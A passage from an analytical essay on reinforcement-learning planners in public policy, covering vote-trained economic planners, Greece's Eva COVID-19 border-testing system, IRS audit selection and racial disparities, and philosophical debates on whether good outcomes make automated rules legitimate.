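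The planner in the fourth row of the table shows why simulated players should imitate real people. It was trained with simulated players who adjusted their contributions only to maximise their own return, and it learned to pay mostly the three tail players, who hold three of the four votes. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the tail players.

The researchers had chosen the rival for training, and the planner ended up resembling it. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed that influence by starting from a random rule. Groups played two games under the same rule and voted for the one they preferred, so the games differed only in how people happened to behave. The team trained imitation players on these votes, improved the planner in simulated elections against copies of itself, and recruited new people to play under the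 improved rule. After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the planner had reached a rule and threshold similar to the first planner's, using about a quarter of the data. It won 54.3 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Since both methods led to similar rules, the first result probably didn't depend on the choice of rival.

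Balaguer and colleagues also found that imitation players trained on early data predicted later participants less and less well, because people contributed and voted differently under each new rule, as the Lucas critique predicts. Collecting new data in every cycle deals with this, but Balaguer and colleagues point out that it requires a setting where people can safely live under unfinished rules. An online game is such a setting, but an economy with a partly trained income tax hardly is.

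### When the planner maximises earnings instead

In a later experiment, the group returned to an objective set by researchers. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a shared pool that players can exhaust. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the planner offers units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, so the pool stays full if everyone keeps 29 per cent of what they receive. The planner's reward is the total that players keep over the whole game.

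In the first test, 160 groups of four played under the planner or one of three fixed rules. Under equal offers, the pool usually collapsed quickly. Offers proportional to what each player had last returned kept the pool going to the end in 60 per cent of games, but never with all four players still in, because anyone who returned nothing got no further offers. Under the planner, 65 per cent of games lasted to the end, just over half of them with all four players. Players kept about 150 per cent more in total than under proportional offers, and shared it more equally. When players returned nothing, the planner typically shut them out for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer.

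The team then wrote a simple formula to imitate this behaviour. When the pool holds R units, the formula divides a fraction (R/200)²² of them equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. That fraction is 100 per cent when the pool is full, 32 per cent at 190 units and 10 per cent at 180. In a final comparison, with 80 groups playing under each system, a retrained planner produced higher total earnings, but the formula distributed earnings more equally. Players judged the formula fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

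The planner did better on its own objective, but the people it governed preferred something else, perhaps partly because the instructions explained how the formula worked but gave only the planner's objective. Koster and colleagues conclude that such planners could inform human policymakers rather than replace them. That fits this result well, since people had turned the planner's behaviour into a rule that others could follow.

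Players can also have a say without a vote. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner to recommend which of 16 players should form or break links in a network. Players could pay a small cost to benefit everyone they were linked to. By the last round, 77.7 per cent did so under the planner, compared with 42.8 per cent in networks that never changed. The researchers set the goal, but each player could refuse any recommendation. The right to refuse protects an individual better than a vote does, because people who lose a vote still have to live under the winning rule. It would not work for taxes, because few people would pay them if they could decline.

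### Voting on goals

In all the votes described so far, people chose between rules they had tried. Zhang and colleagues propose that people vote on the planner's objective instead, in a framework they call Social Environment Design. It repeats four steps:

1. Each person reports their preferences over a list of social welfare functions, such as total utility or the utility of the worst-off person.
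2. A voting rule turns these reports into one objective, w.
3. The planner chooses the rules that maximise w, within the limit described earlier on how far they may move from the starting rules.
4. People live under the new rules for a set number of steps. The next round begins with the economy as they left it, and they vote again.

The planner maximises only the current round's objective, because the next vote may change it. A planner told to maximise total income could therefore empty a fishery just before the next vote, much as a government might overspend before an election. Zhang and colleagues leave longer-term objectives to future work.

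They give two reasons for distinguishing their framework from Democratic AI. Their framework covers economies in general, while Democratic AI covers one kind of game. They also have people vote on objectives and leave the voting rule open, which could help protect minorities from the majority. The second reason seems to combine two separate choices, what to vote on and which voting rule to use. A different voting rule might protect minorities, but designers could also use that rule to choose between tax schedules, and a simple majority can pick a harmful objective as easily as a harmful schedule.

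A better argument for voting on goals is that few voters could compare billions of possible tax schedules, but many have a view on whether the poorest should come first. The goal can also stay the same when changing circumstances call for a different schedule. But nobody can try out a goal before voting for it. A middle earner might vote to raise the lowest income and then find that the planner's way of doing so costs far more than expected.

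Nobody has evidence on how often this would happen, because the paper gives no experimental results. It describes an example in which players pick apples and a planner taxes them. The planner maximises

η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the player with fewest)

where η should come from a vote. In the example, though, η is simply the players' average selfishness, a number between 0 and 1 that the program assigns to each of them at random. This is a poor substitute for a vote, since a selfish player who picks few apples would gain from a low η, but the formula counts that player's selfishness as support for a high one. The example also omits the limit on how far the rules may change.

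### Arrow's theorem

Voting on goals becomes harder with three or more options. Suppose a country has three equal groups of voters who rank growth, equality and clean air as goals for the planner:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Growth | Equality | Clean air |
| B | Equality | Clean air | Growth |
| C | Clean air | Growth | Equality |

Two groups out of three prefer growth to equality, two prefer equality to clean air, and two prefer clean air to growth. If the country votes first on growth against equality and then puts the winner against clean air, clean air wins. But growth wins if the first vote is equality against clean air, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the planner's goal.

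The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other ways of combining rankings can't fully escape such problems. Suppose there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order. Arrow showed that no rule can always produce a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it higher; the collective order of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two; and no single voter dictates the result.

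Voting on objectives can still work, because the theorem shows only that any rule will fail for some sets of rankings, which may be rare in practice. Koster and colleagues found no circles like the one above in their tournament of simulated elections. Voters could also avoid them in the apple-picking example, where they only have to choose a single number, η. If each voter has a favourite value and likes others less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. This generally no longer holds when voters must set two or more weights, such as one for equality and another for pollution. Voters could also give each goal a score, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover, but then someone has to decide whether one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's.

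### Voters who misreport

Voters may also have reasons to lie. Suppose three people want η to be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and the planner uses the average, 0.5. The third person can raise it to 0.57 by asking for 1. Using the median instead removes this incentive, because it stays at 0.4 however much the third person exaggerates. Tacchetti and colleagues note that no such remedy exists in general when voters rank options. With three or more possible winners, a voting rule either sometimes gives voters a reason to lie or has another serious defect, such as letting one voter dictate the result.

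Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reports may be untruthful and leave the problem open. Democratic AI's lottery avoids this problem within a single game, because voting for the better of two referees always raises that referee's chance of selection. However, the votes also help train later planners. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know this may try to influence the resulting rule, and that the training is not guaranteed to withstand such attempts.

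### What protects a minority?

In the unequal games, a planner rewarded for votes could win them by taking from the one rich player and giving to the three poorer ones. Koster and colleagues reply that the danger is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in most societies. This is reasonable, but none of the final tests had one poor player and three rich ones.

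The rich player had some protection because the fund depended on their coins. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as people too ill to work, has no such bargaining power. In the earlier election among three simulated personas, nothing stopped a majority of two from exploiting the third.

The planner's reward does help minorities a little. It rises with each vote, so the planner gains from winning over the fourth player even when the other three already agree. A planner that only needed a majority could ignore that player. The preprint also suggests constraining the reward to protect particular groups, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. Such constraints could work, but voters wouldn't have chosen them, so researchers or legislators would again have to decide which groups deserve protection and how much.

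### Who writes the ballot?

With Democratic AI, researchers don't have to choose between equality and productivity, but they still choose who votes and what the alternatives are. The voters were online workers in two countries. The preprint presents the researchers' choice of alternatives as a safeguard because it keeps people in control, and adds that policymakers would make the final decision on whether to use any rule. Koster and colleagues describe their method as a research tool and reject "AI government". In Social Environment Design, the designers write the list of welfare functions, and the formula that picks the winner can also include the planner's preferences. The paper explains that this allows for moral principles that don't depend on the vote, but it would also let a government outweigh the voters.

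Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership. They suggest choosing voters more carefully, perhaps by lot, and using language models to help people discuss their differences before they vote. In the investment game, players saw charts of one another's contributions and then chose between A and B. Discussion could change the result, because a head player might explain why they stopped contributing or persuade the others to accept a lower threshold. In a democracy, an opposition party can propose an option that the government left off the ballot, but Zhang and colleagues' framework lets designers add a custom welfare function without giving voters a way to propose one.

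## What happened when public bodies used learning systems to allocate tests and audits?

In 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. The American work concerns whose tax returns the US tax agency should audit. Both institutions had fewer tests or audits than they wanted, so they had to decide what those tests or audits were for. Officials and researchers chose these objectives without a vote, and their choices affected travellers and taxpayers.

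### Whom to test at the border

Greece reopened its borders in the summer of 2020 but could test only about a sixth of arrivals for COVID-19. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe the system they built with the government. The government ran it at all 40 points of entry from August to the end of October.

Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arriving. Eva sorted passengers into types, mostly by country, and each day set the number of each type to test at each entry point. The selected passengers isolated for a day or two while a laboratory processed their samples.

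Eva used a bandit, a simple form of RL named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and less familiar ones. For Eva, each type of passenger was a machine, and an infected passenger was a payout. The objective was to maximize the expected number of infections found over the whole period, within each entry point's supply of tests. This objective has no separate term for learning, but learning contributes to it because today's test results improve the choice of tests next week.

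Only about 2 in 1,000 passengers were infected, so small samples could mislead badly. Eva therefore combined each type's results from the past two weeks with a starting estimate based on similar countries:

estimated rate = (a + positives) / (a + b + tests)

Suppose a is 1 and b is 499, which gives a starting estimate of 0.2 per cent. If 1 test in 100 is positive, the raw rate is 1 per cent, but the formula gives 2/600, or 0.33 per cent. If 50 tests in 5,000 are positive, the raw rate is the same, but the formula gives 51/5,500, or 0.93 per cent, because the estimate is based on many more tests.

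Eva then gave each type a score, λ, that also rewards uncertainty:

λ = (1 − γ)m + γE[max(λ, p)]

Here m is the estimated infection rate, p is the unknown true rate, E is the average over the values p might have, and γ is a discount factor. If a type's rate is known to be 0.3 per cent, its score is 0.3 per cent. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 per cent, the estimate is still 0.3 per cent, but with γ at 0.9 the score is 0.46 per cent. Testing the uncertain type is worth more because Eva can keep testing it if the rate turns out to be high and stop if it turns out to be low.

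Results took up to two days, so simply following the scores would have kept sending tests to the same type. Eva therefore lowered its uncertainty estimate for a type each time it assigned that type a test, as if the expected result had already arrived. This reduced the type's score, so other types could rank higher.

Eva learned from data on real people rather than from a simulator. This was feasible because results came back within days and a badly chosen test did limited harm. A tax planner would wait years for comparable feedback.

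### How much did it help?

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October the figure fell to 1.36, because fewer people arrived and Greece could test 31 per cent of them instead of 18.

Greece didn't run random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues estimated what random testing would have found by reweighting Eva's results. If Eva tested 40 per cent of travellers of one type and random testing would have tested 20 per cent, each infection Eva found in that type counts as half. The team was evaluating its own system, but the estimate is based on real test results and known testing rates, which makes it much stronger evidence than a gain measured in a simulator.

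The harder comparison is with testing based on each country's reported cases, deaths or share of positive tests, similar to what the European Union had proposed. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these methods in the peak season and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October. Judged against Eva's own estimates, the public figures were almost useless for telling high-risk countries from low-risk ones.

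The objective counted only infections. Nearly every traveller Eva selected was healthy, but the objective gave no weight to the day or two they spent in isolation. Many people would accept that in a pandemic.

### What Eva knew, and what officials kept for themselves

European privacy law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than a task needs. The team behind Eva, the algorithm Greece used to choose which travellers to test for COVID-19, met lawyers, epidemiologists and policymakers before designing it. They left out occupation, which might have helped predict infection but seemed too invasive. Eva never used age or gender to group travellers, although Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) lists both among the data that decided who was tested. Neither improved the predictions, probably because one person filled in the form for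 a whole household, so Greece could have collected even less data.

Eva chose whom to test entirely automatically, but officials decided whether to "grey-list" a country, which meant that its travellers needed a negative test before departure. Grey-listing cut non-essential travel from a country by about 39 per cent. Officials used Eva's estimates to identify candidates, usually when the infection rate passed 0.5 per cent. The government's COVID-19 task force discussed them, and the prime minister's office authorised the decision. Greece grey-listed ten countries that summer. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting early on Eva's warnings kept out more infected travellers, equal to an additional 6.7 per cent of those Eva caught.

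In theory, the team could also have written a reward for grey-listing by weighing infections against lost tourism. But they found it difficult to get decision-makers to specify those preferences, because they wanted room to consider other factors. Officials were therefore willing to automate a decision with one fairly uncontroversial goal, but kept control of grey-listing, where goals conflicted. That division seems sensible, and it caused little delay, since travellers needed a week's notice of new rules anyway.

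Officials also had to understand the system before they would trust it. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that this need shaped most of their design choices. For example, tests on travellers who seemed only moderately risky could look wasteful, so the team showed policymakers how uncertain each estimate was. Officials soon used the estimates beyond the border too, combining them with travellers' destinations to make risk maps of Greece that helped decide where to send mobile testing units. This was useful in an emergency, but it also shows how easily data collected for one decision can be used for another.

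### Audits that also have to measure

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses audits to recover unpaid tax and to accurately estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. It has traditionally targeted suspicious returns in most audits and used a separate, small random sample to measure the gap. Random audits are good for measurement, but they burden many people who have done nothing wrong.

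Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, designed a bandit algorithm that uses one set of audits both to find unpaid tax and to estimate how much is unpaid across all returns. Each tax return is an option, described by 500 pieces of information, and the reward is the extra tax that an audit finds. The method predicts this amount for every return, groups returns with similar predictions, and draws more audits from the groups with higher predictions. Every return has some chance of selection, so the estimate can later be corrected for the uneven sampling.

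Suppose 100 of 1,000 taxpayers each underpay by $2,000 and the other 900 each underpay by $100, for a total of $290,000. The agency audits 50 people from each group and finds $105,000, whereas 100 random audits would find $29,000 on average. Multiplying the average finding of $1,050 by 1,000 taxpayers would put the total at $1.05 million, which is far too high because the audits overrepresent the first group. People in that group had a 1 in 2 chance of being audited, and the others had a 1 in 18 chance. Multiplying the first group's $100,000 in findings by 2 and the second group's $5,000 by 18 gives the correct total of $290,000.

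Henderson and colleagues tested this on random audits from 2006 to 2014, pretending that the agency could afford 600 a year:

| Method of choosing audits | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimated gap | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
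| Combined method | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The combined method found more than three times as much tax as random audits. Its estimates were right on average, but their spread was twice that of random sampling, so any single estimate could be a long way off. The researchers left deterrence out of the experiment. The Lucas critique is relevant again, because some taxpayers might report less income if they worked out that a new rule rarely selected people like them.

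The IRS did not deploy this bandit. Henderson and colleagues state that no model in the paper would directly select audits, but that the agency was drawing on this and related research to improve its methods.

The IRS has made a similar change to its research audits, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Since tax year 2019, AI models have helped choose which returns to audit. One sample of 1,500 returns gives everyone a chance of selection, with extra emphasis on unfamiliar kinds of error. A second, of 2,500 returns, targets people likely to owe much more tax. This resembles a bandit's division between learning and earning, but it doesn't show that the IRS adopted Henderson and colleagues' algorithm.

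GAO found that the IRS had dropped its traditional sampling method before evaluating the new one, and that no set of documents contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the models. Officials explained that they still considered the project a pilot. A year later, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration concluded in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that the agency could evaluate its selection models better and use audit results in them, as a bandit must to learn from its own choices.

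### The same audits with a different objective

Ordinary IRS audits, which are selected with automated scores and rules rather than RL, provide the clearest evidence that the objective matters. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

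The IRS doesn't record race, so the team estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. The result is a range because they calculated the gap in two ways, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it. They checked the assumptions behind these calculations against North Carolina records of self-reported race.

Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers through the tax system. The main programme for auditing them looked for credits that people had claimed but were not entitled to. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to simulate what would happen if the IRS looked for all unpaid tax instead, while auditing the same number of claimants:

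| Basis for choosing audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Neither simulated objective includes race, but switching from one to the other reverses the disparity because they pick out different mistakes. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and Black claimants made this error more often. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes, since the rules stop people from claiming the child of a partner they live with but haven't married. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately non-Black.

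The choice between looking for the most dollars of overclaimed credit and looking for the most returns with an overclaim did not appear to drive the gap. The objective also doesn't explain the whole gap. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits and by how much, the gap would have been 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.0. Errors in prediction probably account for some of the rest. For instance, the IRS uses birth records to check who may claim a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

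Simulated audits aimed at total unpaid tax found an average of $10,164 per return, against $5,952 for those aimed at credits, the old objective. The old objective allowed cheaper audits, since checking a credit by post costs the IRS about $23 and auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, but the extra revenue far exceeds the extra cost. The agency would still need more trained auditors, or would have to audit fewer people.

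Subtracting audit costs from the reward would create another problem. The cheapest audits are those in which the taxpayer never answers the letter and the IRS cancels the credit. Some of these taxpayers were entitled to the money, and Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. A planner rewarded for revenue minus costs would be rewarded for each wrongly cancelled credit, and could learn to audit the people least able to reply.

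### What the tax agency did next

Congress had not required the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax, so officials could change the priority themselves. In May 2023, a few months after the first version of the study appeared, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. He accepted that Black taxpayers might be facing too many audits and said the IRS was considering a broader objective.

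In September, the IRS (2023) announced that it would substantially reduce postal audits aimed at this credit and several others. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. Its tests suggested that this change would reduce the disparity and find more money per audit. It promised to run two pilots of alternative selection methods and publish the results.

Those plans relied on new funding. A better objective was available, but pursuing it required staff and money as well as a new formula. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Congress later cut the money available from about $79 billion to $26 billion. The IRS's research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. By December 2025, the agency had carried out only 2 of 16 recommendations from three earlier GAO reports, one of which concerned fairness in credit audits.

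The IRS's inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Most are meant to run the agency more efficiently or to detect fraud and unpaid tax. The public inventory leaves out 65 of the 126 because they are too sensitive or are research exempt from disclosure.

Elzayn and colleagues could measure the racial gap because the government gave them access to tax records, and several of them worked at the IRS or the Treasury. They also saw details of the selection process that they were not allowed to publish. A taxpayer who suspected unfair treatment could not have repeated their analysis, much as Aave's token holders could not check the code behind their risk oracles. Greece released more about Eva, including code and combined figures by country and entry point, but privacy law protects the detailed records.

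Even researchers with access may find the American study harder to repeat. It depended on random audits, which show what the IRS would have found among people it didn't suspect. The research programme used to include more than 2,500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit a year, but the redesigned samples include fewer than 500.

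## Is a good outcome enough to make a rule legitimate?

Greece's testing system found more infected travellers than random testing would have, and an elected government had authorised it. Each counts in the system's favour, but philosophers disagree about whether good results could ever make up for a lack of authorisation.

Suppose two countries have identical economies. In the first, parliament debates an income-tax schedule for months and passes it. In the second, a learned planner produces the same schedule, and the finance ministry loads it into the payroll system without a vote. A nurse in either country pays $9,000 a year in income tax and gets the same hospitals and schools. Does the nurse in the second country have a complaint that the nurse in the first does not?

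### Results or procedure

Philosophers call power legitimate if its holder is morally permitted to use it over other people. *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism* (Destri, 2020) describes two main ways of defending democracy's legitimacy. Instrumentalists value democracy for the decisions it produces, while proceduralists consider the process valuable in itself.

An instrumentalist has no obvious reason to treat the two nurses differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) attributes to Joseph Raz the view that an authority normally gains legitimacy by helping people do what they already have reason to do. The nurse has reason to pay a fair share towards hospitals but can't work out what that share is. If following the planner's schedule brings her closer to it than her own judgement would, the planner seems to qualify just as much as a parliament does.

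Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, describe and reject a strict version of this view, in which power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative could. An awkward consequence is that parliament's tax would stop being legitimate as soon as a planner who could design a slightly better one became available.

Instrumentalists don't have to go that far. Brinkmann, in *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy*, treats democracy as a secondary value. An instrumentalist may also prefer parliament for its results after the first year, because voters can remove a parliament that handles a recession badly, whereas the second country has no regular way to replace its planner.

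Proceduralists think the second nurse has a complaint even if the planner never makes a mistake, but they describe the complaint differently. Thomas Christiano argues that people who disagree about justice can publicly treat one another as equals only by giving everyone an equal say. The planner may give the nurse's utility the same weight as anyone else's, but other people decided what counts as her utility.

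Philip Pettit is concerned with domination, as in the earlier case of the kind master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes a just state, whose social order protects everyone from domination, from a legitimate one, which imposes that order appropriately. A state can be either without being the other. The second nurse's tax may be just, but whoever runs the planner could retrain it next year, and she would have no control over that.

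Fabienne Peter has argued that there is a good case for deciding a question democratically when nobody has independent authority on the correct answer. A well-tested planner might acquire such authority on how much revenue a tax will raise, but it is hard to see how it could do so on how much equality is worth.

### Why expertise isn't authority

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) holds that the quality of decisions matters, but he rejects rule by experts. He coined the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone who knows what should be done has the right to give orders: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

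He answers that a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. He excludes some views, such as the belief that one race may rule another. Even if the pope knew God's will, a state couldn't coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. An economist's distrust of a planner's simulator is at least as reasonable as the atheists' doubt, because the best tax depends heavily on assumptions about behaviour. A long public record of accurate forecasts could weaken the economist's distrust, but it would not settle disagreements about which forecast outcome is best.

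Estlund also thinks a fair procedure is not enough. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could choose between two tax bills by tossing a coin, since a coin toss gives no citizen more influence than another. Hardly anyone would accept this, so he concludes that a procedure must also tend to produce good decisions, or at least better ones than chance would. He compares such a procedure to a jury trial. A conviction obliges the jailer to hold the prisoner even if the jury was wrong, but only because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth.

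Now suppose both tax schedules charge each nurse $500 more than justice requires. On Estlund's view, the first nurse still has to pay, provided parliament heard and answered objections like hers and the tax leaves her enough for a decent life. The second nurse had no such hearing, so the same $500 is much harder to justify to her. This seems to me the best argument for requiring more than good results, because any real tax system will get some people's tax wrong, and those people need a reason to pay anyway.

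The coin toss also suggests a legitimate use for planners. If a parliament's authority depends partly on whether it makes decent decisions, using a planner to expose a loophole before the vote strengthens that authority.

### Who gave the software its power?

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that research on automated decisions has largely neglected legitimacy. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they ask who holds power, how the holders use it and for what purpose. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how someone uses power, so they don't explain why that person should have it. For example, even if you invest brilliantly and your friend wastes money, you aren't entitled to take over your friend's savings.

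They also distinguish legitimacy from public acceptance. People regarded Enron and Volkswagen as upstanding until their misconduct became public, and people tend to stop questioning an institution once it is part of daily life. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, prefers the sociological meaning, on which power is legitimate if the people under it believe it is rightful. Good performance doesn't guarantee legitimacy in this sense either. Abiri points out that social media gave far more people an audience, yet the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech. But the two meanings call for different remedies. A campaign that persuaded the second nurse to trust the planner would make the planner more legitimate in the sociological sense, but it wouldn't settle whether the planner is morally legitimate.

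Stone and Mittelstadt require new authorisation when software changes who decides or what they can decide. A tax office that automates the arithmetic in an existing law doesn't need it, because it is using power it already has. Their example of a change that does need it is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants to help judges decide whom to detain before trial. It gave Northpointe, the company that built it, an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. By the same test, a contractor who chooses a tax planner's welfare function has gained a new power, even if a minister signs every tax schedule.

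That authorisation could come from consent, which must be informed and voluntary. Consent suits services that people can do without, such as a lending protocol, since depositors could keep their tokens elsewhere. But depositors can't give informed consent to code that the operator keeps secret. Consent doesn't suit taxes, because nobody can opt out. Using the roads doesn't count as agreeing to the tax either because, as Estlund points out, people can't consent to something without realising it.

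Another possible source of legitimacy is public reason, John Rawls's idea that the state should justify its basic rules by reasons no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt think this works for constitutional rights but rarely for detailed choices. Reasonable people can agree that courts should be fair and still disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime. They can likewise disagree about how much weight a tax planner's reward should give to equality.

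Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which every citizen has equal influence over who gets power and within what limits. Citizens don't have to settle technical details. For example, legislatures and regulators tell insurers how much capital to hold and forbid discrimination, and the insurers then set premiums. Real democracies fall short of equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

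The insurance comparison is sensible, but someone has to separate technical details from political choices. In a tax planner, the discount factor, the assumed response to taxes and the list of available taxes all look technical, but each can change who pays. A legislature that voted on the welfare function and left the rest to engineers would have authorised much less of the result than it believed.

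### The power to define the problem

Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, use fishing quotas to show how much apparently technical design choices matter. In their example, an RL agent trains on a simulated fish population. The state is the number of fish, the action is a quota, and the reward is the catch. The agent would have learned a different policy if its designers had included the wider ecosystem in the state or let it close particular areas at particular times.

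An invented example shows what the simple version can leave out. Suppose a sea can hold 100,000 tonnes of fish, and the stock grows by 0.4N(1 − N/100) a year, where N is the stock in thousands of tonnes. Growth peaks at 10,000 tonnes a year when the stock is 50,000 tonnes, so a planner that maximises the long-run catch will keep it there. If the local seabirds need a stock of 70,000 tonnes, protecting them would reduce the sustainable catch to 8,400 tonnes. Many citizens might gladly give up 16 per cent of the catch for the birds, but they will never see that option if the planner's simulator contains only fish. The reward is also the same whether two trawlers or 200 small boats land the catch, although the difference matters a great deal to the people who work on the small boats.

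Chapman and colleagues adapt the political theorist Steven Lukes's account of power, in which people have power if they can make the decision, set the agenda or shape what others take for granted. The person who defines an RL system's states and actions has the third kind of power. For example, one experimental RL system picks from a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and a nature protection policy, so officials who rely on it may never consider anything else. A government using a climate projection has to think of its own response. Companies with money at stake have an interest in which policies an RL system can choose from.

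The same paper concedes that this problem isn't unique to RL, since officials already define environmental problems in ways that favour some interests. It also notes that most uses of RL in environmental policy were still proposals. It warns that the power to define these problems would move to software developers, and that outsiders would find a learned policy harder to question than a simpler model.

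### Can optimisation replace politics?

Some enthusiasts hope that AI will find apolitical solutions to social problems. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) calls this circular reasoning. An optimiser needs an objective, and when people disagree about the objective, they have to negotiate one before the system can start, so the system can't produce that agreement for them.

How much people must negotiate depends on the task. Using AI to predict when a machine will break down is uncontroversial, because everybody wants the machine to work and few people mind how. Parents may all want their children to learn more, yet disagree about whether to collect data on the children's behaviour to achieve it. A system for making "better political decisions" doesn't even have an agreed goal. Rehak also mentions plans to end world hunger with AI. Someone would first have to decide whether cancelling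 debts or rewriting trade treaties counts as an option, and who should pay.

This refutes the claim that a planner could remove politics from taxation, but a parliament could still agree on an objective and then use a planner to pursue it. The objective also doesn't always have to be settled as strictly in advance as the argument suggests, because people often discover what they want by seeing what different objectives would lead to. Rehak accepts that AI can help calculate such scenarios.

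*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) bears on whether AI could work out the objective from what people say they want, without a vote on objectives. Revel and Pénigaud examine systems that summarise the opinions of large groups, and conclude that the summaries should inform decisions but not bind anyone. They argue that there is no single collective will to discover. In one of their examples, four voters rank three options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. Option A wins if only first choices count, but B wins by 9 points to 8 if a first place earns two points and a second place one. They also warn that anyone who claimed to have captured the people's will perfectly could silence opponents in its name.

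Gilbert and colleagues raise a related objection about what happens once a planner is running. They object to a company with a fleet of self-driving cars working out a city's reward function for traffic by adjusting routes and prices, even if this is possible in theory and might seem more efficient than waiting for residents to boycott the service or demand new zoning laws. They object partly because no company has a complete list of what matters in a city. They also argue that such governance would displace a core function of democratic dissent, helping to define what a good outcome is.

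Residents might block a street that the fleet uses as a shortcut. A planner that minimises travel time would record a four-minute delay for 300 passengers and learn to avoid the street on protest days. But the residents think that children should be able to play there, which is an argument about what the street is for. The designers could add children's play to the reward, but only if someone treats the residents as people with an argument instead of as an obstacle. The US tax agency reconsidered its audit priorities after researchers made this kind of argument, that it was looking for the wrong thing, which it could not have learned by predicting overclaimed credits more accurately.

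### The case for delegating anyway

These criticisms can make ordinary government sound more democratic than it is. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and since 1997 an unelected committee at the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate to meet it. The usual reason is that ministers may be tempted to cut rates before an election, even if inflation rises afterwards. Some central banks have more freedom. The European Union's treaties require price stability, and the European Central Bank itself decided that this means 2 per cent inflation. Many regulators also turn broad laws into exact limits. If unelected officials can legitimately pursue a target set by elected ones, defenders of planners can fairly ask why software could not.

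Human policymakers also have interests of their own. A minister can give a tax break to an industry that funds the governing party, whereas a planner has no campaign to pay for. It is therefore fair to compare the planner with actual parliaments, where a wealthy donor often has more influence than a nurse. But a planner wouldn't end lobbying, because lobbyists would have good reason to target the reward function and the list of available taxes, where fewer voters would notice them.

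A written objective is also easier to inspect than the weights implicit in an ordinary budget, so the nurse's union could argue for a different weight without first having to infer the current one. But publishing the reward doesn't explain the rule learned from it, as the AI Economist's tax schedule showed.

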